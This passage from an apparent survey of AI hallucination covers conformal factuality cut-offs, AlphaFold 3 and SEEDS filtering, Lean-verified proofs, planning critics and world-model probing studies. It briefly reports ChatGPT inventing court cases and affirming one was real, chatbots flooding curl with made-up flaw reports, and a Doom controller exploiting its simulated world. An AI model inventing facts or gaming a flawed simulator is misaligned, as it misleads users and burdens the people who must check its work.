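All these signals produce a score, and someone still has to decide how high is high enough. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off so that a stated share of outputs, say 80%, will contain no false claims. The method removes doubtful claims from an output instead of rejecting the whole:

1. Collect n outputs, split each into claims, and give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more versions of the output and counted how many contained the claim.
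2. Have people mark each claim true or false. For each output, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims.
3. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. If α is the tolerated share of outputs with an error, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For every new output, delete the claims that score below this cut-off and merge the rest into a text.

With 50 outputs and α = 0.2, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 50 checked outputs and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The cut-off that the new output needs is then equally likely to hold any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 41 is 41/51, or just over 80%.

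Exchangeability fails if users start asking about different subjects. For example, the guarantee for a cut-off set on biographies of film stars doesn't extend to biographies of village councillors. Even when the assumption holds, the 80% is an average over all outputs. If three-quarters of the requests concern famous people and 95% of those outputs are fully correct, the share of fully correct outputs for everyone else could be 35%. The result also varies with which examples people happen to check. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, the share of correct outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

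"Correct" here means only that no remaining claim is false by the checkers' standard. An empty output passes, as does one that leaves out something important. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method requires only that each remaining claim be true on its own. The method can therefore delete a doubtful step in a mathematical argument and leave a conclusion with no support.

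The cost in lost content depends on the task. These are approximate results for GPT-4, with 50 examples of each task:

| Task | Gain in fully correct outputs | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | From 25% to 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 15 percentage points | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 15 percentage points | A tenth |

One biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his newspaper career and teaching but lost his date and place of birth and his award nominations.

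Scoring claims by how often they recur brings back the problem of repeated errors. A false claim that appears in all five extra versions gets a top score. The guarantee still holds because people marked that claim false during calibration, which raises the cut-off, but the higher cut-off deletes more true claims from every output.

### Choosing a signal

1. Start with the error that would do the most harm. If the worry is invented details about obscure people or products, repeated sampling suits it well, because such details tend to vary. If the worry is a misconception or an out-of-date fact, the model will probably repeat it, and the answer needs checking against an outside source. A second model is only a partial substitute. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 accepted the same wrong statements more often than chance would predict.
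2. See what access allows. With text alone, the choice is between stated confidence and agreement. Token probabilities add a free signal, though a doubtful one in a model trained as an assistant. A probe is worth building only with access to internal activations (or an open model to read the text) and a supply of marked answers from the same kind of work.
3. Fit the method to the budget. Asking for a percentage takes one answer. Two answers with percentages are a good choice for reasoning models, whose answers are long and expensive. Semantic entropy with ten answers also needs up to 90 comparisons of meaning, if all ten differ. Where money allows several answers, vary the wording of the question as well.
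4. Test the signal on answers from the intended use that people have checked, since it may be useless there or even point the wrong way. The same answers show how often answers with a given score are right, so the developer can set the cut-off to match the cost of an error. For long texts in which a partial answer is still useful, the checked examples can set a conformal cut-off instead.

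## Using fallible outputs safely: filters, checks and ensembles

Biologists use AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of molecules, even though it sometimes invents structure where the real molecule has none. They can do so because further steps discard many of its errors and warn users about others. Rathkopf argues from cases like this that scientists can rely on outputs that may be hallucinated if the whole workflow is reliable, even when the model alone is not. The workflow consists of the model and every step that filters, qualifies or tests its outputs before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

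### Reliability without understanding

The thesis belongs to a tradition in philosophy called reliabilism. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, or how it works. A child with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if the child knows nothing about optics.

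Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computers in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but they argue that people can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process. Durán lists evidence for reliability, including benchmark tests, calibration and the standards of the scientific community.

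A track record alone is weaker evidence. A model that did well on the last thousand proteins may do badly on the next if that protein is of an unfamiliar kind. The philosopher Eamon Duede calls reliance on past performance "brute inductivism". Rathkopf argues that the inferences succeed because of what scientists already know about their subject. They use this knowledge to filter out bad outputs before they reach the user, or to qualify outputs so that the user knows how far to trust each part.

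### AlphaFold 3

Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 produced one best estimate of a structure and typically drew these disordered stretches as long ribbons, which biologists learned to recognise. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fine detail is sharp even when the network's placement of the atoms is uncertain, so an invented fold can look as sharp as a real one.

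The developers first tried to prevent the error by adding structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data, a step they call cross-distillation. The older model usually represents disordered stretches as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. A loop is also wrong, since the real protein does not hold that shape either, but biologists recognize it as a sign of disorder, whereas they would take a compact fold literally. Cross-distillation greatly reduced the invented folds without eliminating them.

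The program then generates 25 candidate structures for each molecule by default and ranks them. The ranking depends partly on the confidence head, a part of the network that Abramson and colleagues trained to predict how far a candidate is from the experimental structure. It also depends on chemistry. Atoms cannot overlap, so candidates with many overlaps lose points. Disordered stretches are loose and leave more of the protein in contact with the surrounding water, so candidates with more exposed surface gain points.

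Rathkopf emphasises that the confidence head learned a different task from the part that generates structures, so it can detect errors that the generator keeps making. But the two are not fully independent, because both use the same internal description of the molecule. If that description is wrong, the generator may produce a bad structure and the confidence head may give it a high score.

Some errors also survive the ranking. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces the wrong one. In a test on small molecules bound to proteins, the researchers divided a candidate's score by 100 if it had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein. Even so, 4.4% of the predictions had the wrong handedness. With this penalty, a flawed candidate should normally win only if all 25 are flawed. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of a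 flaw, that would happen about once in 34 million cases, so the candidates must tend to share their errors.

The user receives the top-ranked structure with a score from 0 to 100 for each atom, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the structure is around that atom. Invented folds typically have very low scores, but this only protects users who check them. A review article, *AlphaFold 3*, puts the scores well below 50 in many cases, but warns that researchers may still misjudge these folds because they lack the distinctive look that AlphaFold 2 gave to such regions.

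Rathkopf relies on evidence that the confidence scores are accurate, and cites a test in which low scores identified disordered regions in proteins outside the training set. In their main analysis of confidence, Abramson and colleagues found that higher scores went with more accurate predictions. They used structures released between May 2022 and January 2023, while the training structures all dated from September 2021 or earlier. But they did not exclude newly released proteins that closely resemble older ones, so the analysis provides less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of protein.

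### SEEDS and the weather

Filtering and scoring work on one output at a time. Weather forecasters cope with error in another way, by producing many forecasts and using them together. They run a simulation repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions and call the collection of results an ensemble. If frost occurs in 150 of 500 forecasts, its frequency in the ensemble is 30%.

Each simulation takes a lot of computing, so weather centres can afford only 10 to 50 per forecast. This is too few for rare events. If an event has probability p and the N forecasts are independent, the typical relative error in its estimated probability is

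√((1 − p) / (pN))

For an event with a 1% chance, this is about 180% with 31 forecasts, 44% with 512 and 10% with 10,000.

Google Research's SEEDS model produces large ensembles with little computation. *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) describes how this diffusion model uses two forecasts from the US weather service's 31-member ensemble to generate 512 more in a few minutes. Each is a global map of eight quantities, such as pressure, temperature and wind. None of the 31 original forecasts made a week before the July 2022 heatwave was as hot near Lisbon as the actual weather, but a generated ensemble of 16,384 members covered such temperatures.

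For Rathkopf, a single member is a hallucination only if it shows physically impossible weather. One possible test uses hydrostatic balance, the near-equality between the upward push of air pressure and the weight of the air. Warm air is lighter, so a layer of it must be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure. For dry air, the thickness is

h = (R·T / g) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

where T is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its bottom and top, R is 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The layer between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals should be about 5,270 metres thick at 260 kelvins and 5,480 metres thick at 270. A map that gave the warmer layer the smaller thickness would be impossible, even if each number looked normal alone.

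Li and colleagues do not report this check, and their maps include temperatures at only two levels, so a tester could apply it only approximately. Instead, they compared the generated maps with real weather and with the physical simulations. The spatial patterns looked right, and so did the way pressure varied with conditions higher up. But they acknowledge that hallucinations in individual members "cannot be ruled out".

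In a large ensemble, a few bad members can change the frequency of an event only slightly. Suppose that 10 of the 512 members are physically impossible, and that 140 of the other 502 show frost. The frequency of frost is 27.3% if none of the bad members shows it and 29.3% if all of them do, so the bad members can change the frequency by at most 10/512, or just under 2 percentage points.

An error of two percentage points can still be large for a rare event. If 5 sound members show extreme heat and all 10 bad ones do too, the estimated frequency rises from about 1% to 3%. This matters for SEEDS because forecasting rare events is a main reason to want large ensembles.

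Correlated errors are worse. If 200 of the 512 members show frost because of the same mistake, they can move the frequency by 39 percentage points. Generating more members doesn't help, since the same share of them will be wrong. Such errors are plausible here because every member comes from the same network and the same two initial forecasts.

Detecting shared errors requires comparing the whole ensemble with real weather. Li and colleagues trained SEEDS on data from 2000 to 2019 and tested it on 2022. One of their tests ranks the real temperature at a given place and time among the members' temperatures. Over many places and days, it should take every rank equally often. If it is often higher than nearly all the members, the ensemble is too cold. The US ensemble had this fault over California and Nevada. The version of SEEDS that also learned from a reconstruction of past weather reduced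 the problem. It predicted temperatures near the ground better than the full US ensemble did, and pressure and wind about as well.

This comparison also allows a forecaster to treat a frequency as a probability. If 30 of 100 ensemble members show rain, the chance of rain isn't necessarily 30%, because modellers chose how to produce the members rather than drawing them at random from all the possible weather. Forecasters have to show that such frequencies matched the weather in the past, and have reason to think that conditions are still similar.

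Rathkopf's argument from ensembles doesn't apply to everyone who uses an ensemble. As Li and colleagues point out, planning a ship's route or forecasting energy supply depends on the combination of conditions in different places, so these users need individual maps to be realistic. If a captain plans a route from one impossible map, the other 511 maps in the ensemble don't correct the error.

Generated ensembles have continued to improve. *Understanding machine learning weather prediction by designing a cost-efficient model* reports that Google DeepMind's diffusion-based GenCast did better than the European weather centre's 50-member ensemble on more than 96% of the measures tested.

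### Objections to the workflow view

Ramón Alvarado argues that computational reliabilists underestimate the problem of opacity. To use a model in rigorous work, scientists need to know how and why it fails, but they usually can't trace an error in a neural network to a particular step. Reliabilists must then either explain where the errors come from, which means confronting the opacity they hoped to avoid, or accept that their evidence of reliability is too weak for rigorous science.

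Rathkopf replies that the dilemma assumes scientists must assess the model by itself. AlphaFold 3's developers can't say which numbers in the network cause it to predict a false fold, but they know that this error occurs in disordered regions, which have no fixed structure. That was enough for them to make the ranking favor predictions with more exposed surface.

I find the reply convincing for known kinds of error. Alvarado's worry remains for the others, because nobody can design a filter for an error that nobody has thought of. Rathkopf acknowledges that a weather map could be inconsistent in too many ways for anyone to write a test for each. Comparing the whole ensemble with the actual weather can reveal an error whatever its cause, but only if similar conditions occurred during the test period.

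Duede objects that reliability matters less than it seems because AI is a tool for discovery, not justification. On this view, scientists use a model to find hypotheses worth testing and believe one only after an experiment supports it. The distinction goes back to Karl Popper, who held that the theory of knowledge concerns how people test ideas, not how they come up with them.

Rathkopf answers that the two are hard to separate in practice. Scientists decide which suggestions deserve an expensive experiment partly by judging how reliable their source is. The developers of AlphaFold also had theoretical reasons to expect accurate predictions before anyone had tested the system on a large scale. One can add that some people have to act before an output can be tested. A forecast can be checked against the weather two weeks later, but by then it is too late to evacuate a town. Duede's account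 therefore fits cases in which a decisive test follows every output, as in much of protein design, but not forecasting.

For a reliabilist, removing errors gives a positive reason to believe what is left, contrary to the related complaint that filters provide no such reason. If a model produces 60 true statements and 40 false ones, and a filter removes 30 of the false ones, the share of true statements rises from 60% to 86%.

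Reliabilists also face an older difficulty, the generality problem, which applies to workflows too. The process behind a prediction belongs to many classes, and each class may have a different success rate. AlphaFold 3 is very accurate on many proteins, but in one test it correctly placed single sugar units attached to proteins only 46% of the time. Someone who wants to know where a sugar sits should use the 46% figure. The best guide is generally the success rate for the narrowest class that has enough test cases.

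### Checks that settle the matter: proofs and plans

Mathematics has the strictest checks. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same regardless of where the proof came from, so a mathematician can accept a verified proof even from a model that often makes mistakes.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from work with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read carefully. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification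 of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they mean. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If someone mistakenly wrote it to cover only zeros with a real part greater than 1, Lean would accept a proof that established nothing about the hypothesis, because the function has no zeros there. People also have to check that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption. Both checks take much less work than reading the proof, because they involve only the statement, the definitions behind it and a short list of axioms.

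Planning problems often allow a similar check, since a program can simulate a plan and test whether it reaches the goal. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea in a proposal called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, a set of external critics tests it, and the model uses their objections to try again. If the critics are sound, any plan that passes is correct by their standard, no matter how many bad plans came before it. But the system finds a solution only if the model eventually suggests one.

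The researchers found that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 puzzles about stacking blocks, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, a change that would not affect ordinary planning software. These results and the paper's blanket claim that language models cannot plan describe models that are long out of date.

Its argument for external checking has held up better. In one experiment, GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, then criticised its own answers. The self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

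Even a weak generator can be useful with a sound external critic. If each attempt at a plan independently has a 12% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The true figure is lower if the model keeps making the same mistake, because further attempts at a hard problem then add little.

### Filters that let some errors through: protein design

Protein designers have used the word "hallucination" in a favourable sense, much as Mjolsness did for fingerprints. *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (Anishchenko and colleagues, 2021) started with random sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A network trained to predict structure predicted almost no clear structure for them. A program then changed the sequences little by little, favouring changes that sharpened the network's predictions, until the network predicted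 a definite fold.

They made 129 of these proteins in bacteria, and 27 were well behaved and gave measurements that fitted the predicted folds. The researchers determined the full structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions. About four-fifths of the designs were not among the 27, but the project still produced new proteins because laboratory tests could identify the ones that had worked.

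General-purpose language models can now do some of this. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. The proteins were meant to bind to five target molecules, and there was evidence of binding for all five. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

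Laboratory tests cost time and money, so designers first use software to remove unpromising candidates. For illustration, suppose a filter passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. The proportion of passing candidates that are good depends heavily on the proportion that were good before filtering.

| Of 1,000 candidates | If 11% are good | If 1% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates that pass | 99 | 9 |
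| Bad candidates that pass | 44.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of passing candidates that are good | 69% | 15% |
| Laboratory tests per success, without the filter | 9.1 | 100 |
| Laboratory tests per success, with the filter | 1.4 | 6.5 |

Multiplying the odds that a candidate is good by 0.9/0.05, or 18, gives the same results. At 11%, the odds start at about 0.12 to 1 and rise to about 2.2 to 1, a 69% chance. The filter works equally well in both columns, but in the second, anyone who trusted a design merely because it passed would usually be wrong.

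A share of 15% is still much better than 1% for a designer who will test every survivor anyway, but even 69% may be far too low for a user who will not test anything. A real filter would probably help less with OpenAI's designs than the table suggests, because specialised models had already removed some of the candidates it would catch.

### Weak checks: research proposals

Choices about which research to pursue are harder to check, because a proposal may take months to carry out and may fail through bad luck or poor execution. Companies that want AI to do research still need some way to select ideas. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present a collection of 1,099 real proposals for testing models, warn that automated researchers without a reliable first filter may pursue flawed methods on a large scale.

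When no decisive test exists, people usually rely on expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion, barely better than chance. It was 68% after discussion, counting only preferences in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

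To get a clearer standard, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another human researcher would agree on these 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even this result is only weak evidence that the model does better than chance. Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

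Suppose a filter based on such judgements passed 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. It would multiply the odds that a proposal is good by only 1.5, so if 11% of all proposals were good, about 16% of those that passed would be good. This suggests that a weak judge adds little, though the comparison is rough because the 60% on the test is a rate for choosing between two proposals.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because a model could disagree with them and be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) raises this possibility about its own test, which measures whether models anticipate the research that people later publish. In a blind comparison meant to check this, experts judged AI proposals that nobody had pursued to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the models had not anticipated. Different preferences alone therefore don't explain the gap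 between the models' proposals and published research, although this comparison also relies on expert opinion rather than results.

### Conditions for use

The filter table suggests a general test of whether a fallible model is worth using. Let g be the share of candidates that are good, s the share of good ones that pass the check, and f the share of bad ones that pass. Let B be the benefit of a good output, H the harm from a bad one that passes, and c the cost of producing and checking a candidate. The model is worth using if

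g·s·B − (1 − g)·f·H − c > 0

Ignoring c, if 11% of candidates are good, using the outputs that pass the invented filter does more good than harm on average as long as a bad output does less than 2.2 times as much harm as a good one does good. If only 1% are good, the limit falls to 0.18 times. Each condition below controls one part of this calculation or makes it possible to estimate.

**The check must be independent of the model.** Otherwise f may be close to 1. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. A search of a legal database would have exposed the inventions in minutes. Signals from the model itself, such as its stated confidence, can help users decide what to check first, but they cannot replace an independent check.

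**Checking an output must take less work than producing the answer some other way.** If a doctor has to read a patient's whole record to check that a summary has left nothing out, the summary saves little time. The work of checking can also fall on people other than those who used the model. In 2025 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a stream of reports about security flaws that chatbots had made up. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. A false report took almost no effort to write, but several people had to examine it. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026.

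**Users must be able to tolerate the errors that get through.** When a protein fails to bind, a laboratory has to run one more test. In medical imaging, Rathkopf mentions a model that added a line resembling a fracture to an image of an unbroken bone. If a hospital processes 10,000 scans with a model that adds a false feature to 1% of them, and a check misses 5% of those, five patients may still get treatment they don't need. A check with the same miss rate would be more than good enough for a protein laboratory. Users also have to tolerate losing the good outputs that a filter rejects, which is easy when they can generate more and harder when they are looking for one rare discovery.

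**Combining checks works best when their errors are independent.** Two filters that each pass 5% of bad candidates will together pass 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they make the same ones. Repeated outputs from one model can also share errors. For example, the protein cereblon is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when certain drugs are. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. All ten samples they show for the protein on its own are closed, so a vote among them would have given the wrong answer.

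**Someone must already know enough about the subject to build the check.** Li and colleagues left rainfall out of SEEDS because the record of past weather they used for checking has known biases in rainfall. They could have trained a model to produce rain maps, but they would have had no good way to check the maps' accuracy. Rathkopf concludes that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow without mature knowledge of the subject.

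This last condition still allows such models to be used at the frontier of knowledge, where they would be most valuable, because the knowledge needed to check an answer can be much older and simpler than the answer. Chemists knew that atoms cannot overlap long before anyone could predict how a protein folds, and the rules of logic that Lean applies were settled decades before some of the theorems it has checked were proved.

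## Testing whether a model has an accurate internal model of the world

Nobody can check every output in advance, so a user may want to know whether a model's past successes will carry over to new cases. An internal world model is a system's representation of its environment and how that environment changes. A system with an accurate one should cope with unfamiliar situations, where a system that has only learned patterns in its training data may fail.

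Researchers can study what a model represents internally, what it predicts and what it states, and these can differ. Liu and colleagues note that a model can represent a chessboard well and still make overconfident claims about it. A model with a poor representation of the board can also avoid false claims by abstaining.

### Reading a board position from activations

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules, yet the model's top-ranked move in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time.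 Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while a probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best point in the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe may compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. One piece of evidence against this is that the same kind of probe got at least 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, even though that network's activity also carries some information about the moves.

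Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it was using the information that the probe had detected.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes every turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes using labels of this kind classified about 99.5% of squares correctly in the later layers. This largely answers the worry that the probe was working out the Othello position itself, because a linear probe is too simple to do that.

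Studies of other models have found similar results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a model trained on chess games represented both the board position and the players' skill.

### Treating the same place as the same place

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. The paper proves that a model that perfectly predicts which moves are legal must have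 recovered the rules completely, but nearly perfect predictions guarantee very little about how well it has recovered them.

Two stricter tests have been proposed for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after a sequence s, meaning those in which it gives every token a probability above 1%.

- **Compression:** if sequences s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
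- **Distinction:** if they lead to different states, let B be the set of shortest continuations that are valid after s₁ but not after s₂. The model's score is the share of B that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂:

|B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|

The tested models were trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and some from random wandering.

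| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked least likely, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%. The model trained on random routes handled detours well at both rates.

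The researchers also drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Even the map for the model trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

Variety in the training data mattered for Othello too. The model trained on random games scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. The championship model also failed when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. Skilled players avoid many positions that random play reaches, so their games contain less information about the rules.

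### Orbits and gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could make the same step. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

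To see what it had learned, they gave it a related task with few examples, since someone who knows Newton's law needs only a little data to work out forces. They trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

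F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The network started with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

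They instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δt

next ≈ 2 · current − previous + acceleration · Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on the current position. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, the force was less clear (about 0.9), but the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998). The network with the longer history also made better predictions.

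So two networks can predict the same orbits with different internal models, and the better predictor need not be the one that represents the force. The result does not fully answer the 2025 experiment. Every planet in the new data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force.

### Physics in generated video

Video generators give similar evidence. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models on simple simulated videos of moving and colliding shapes. The models followed the laws of motion for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the most similar training example. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a square.

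Physics-IQ, a 2025 test from Google DeepMind and others, used real film of events such as falling objects and pouring liquids. Models had to continue each clip, and a score of 100 meant the continuation was as close to the real event as a second take of it. The best model scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora produced some of the most realistic-looking videos but scored only about 10. These models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current ones would do, but they do show that a model can produce realistic-looking video with incorrect physics.

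### What models state about simulated worlds

The HalluWorld benchmark from Liu and colleagues tests whether a model's statements match the true state of a world. It has 839 questions about small grid worlds with rooms, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about records of an AI agent's work at a computer terminal. A program tracks the true state of each grid and chess position, and the terminal answers come from records of the files, so no person has to judge what is true.

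The table gives the percentage of false answers for four models. The first three reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Grids: visible facts | Grids: cause and effect | Chess: all | Terminal: all | Terminal: not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| o3 | 0.3 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
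| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 29.0 | 62.9 | 38.4 | 47.1 |

The strongest models rarely misread what they were shown. They had more trouble predicting what an action would do or how a flood would spread, and in the terminal they often gave a definite answer when the correct one was "cannot determine". An accurate internal representation of the files would not prevent that last error, because the model also has to recognise what the representation leaves out.

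Extended reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.5's error rate in chess was 48.3% without it and 0.3% with it, though the reasoning version also had a much higher output limit. In the grid worlds, extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gave the model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

Models also relied too heavily on written text. On one grid level, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was higher with an accurate notice explaining the rules (42.0%) than without one (28.4%). Adding a chess record with two pieces swapped raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, although the correct board was also visible.

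These tests cannot establish what a model represents internally, because a model that immediately gives a wrong answer may still have all the information it needs to work out the right one, as the 48-point difference for GPT-5.5 shows.

### Practising inside a dream

Some generative models simulate an environment so that another program can practise without the cost or danger of real trials. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described this as training inside a dream. One of their networks compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. A very small controller then learned to play using only those predictions.

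The game was a version of Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, and the score was the number of time steps survived. The controller sometimes learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which did not work in the real game. At a temperature of 0.1, which made the simulation almost deterministic, the controller averaged 2,086 in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, below the 210 scored by random play. At a temperature of 1.15, it averaged 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game, because a less predictable simulation was harder to exploit. Too much randomness, however, made the simulation too hard to learn from.

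Any search for the plan with the highest predicted score favours plans whose scores the simulation overestimates, even if the search isn't designed to exploit errors. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the simulation's errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve. The plan with the highest predicted score will then be overestimated by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error, on average. A simulation that is accurate on average can therefore still overestimate the score of the plan that a search selects.

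### Three kinds of hallucination in simulated worlds

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a simulator with 350 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on video from 200 simulated tasks, such as walking, moving objects and playing arcade games. The simulator encodes each frame, predicts the next encoded frame from the chosen action, and decodes the result into a picture. They describe three kinds of hallucination:

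- **Perceptual:** the simulator misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-ignoring:** the predicted future looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. The researchers detect this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error barely changes.
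- **Scene-diverging:** a longer prediction drifts into something impossible, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They argue that all three occur mainly where the training data are sparse. They measure three warning signs that need no correct answers. One decodes a predicted frame, encodes it again and measures the change:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

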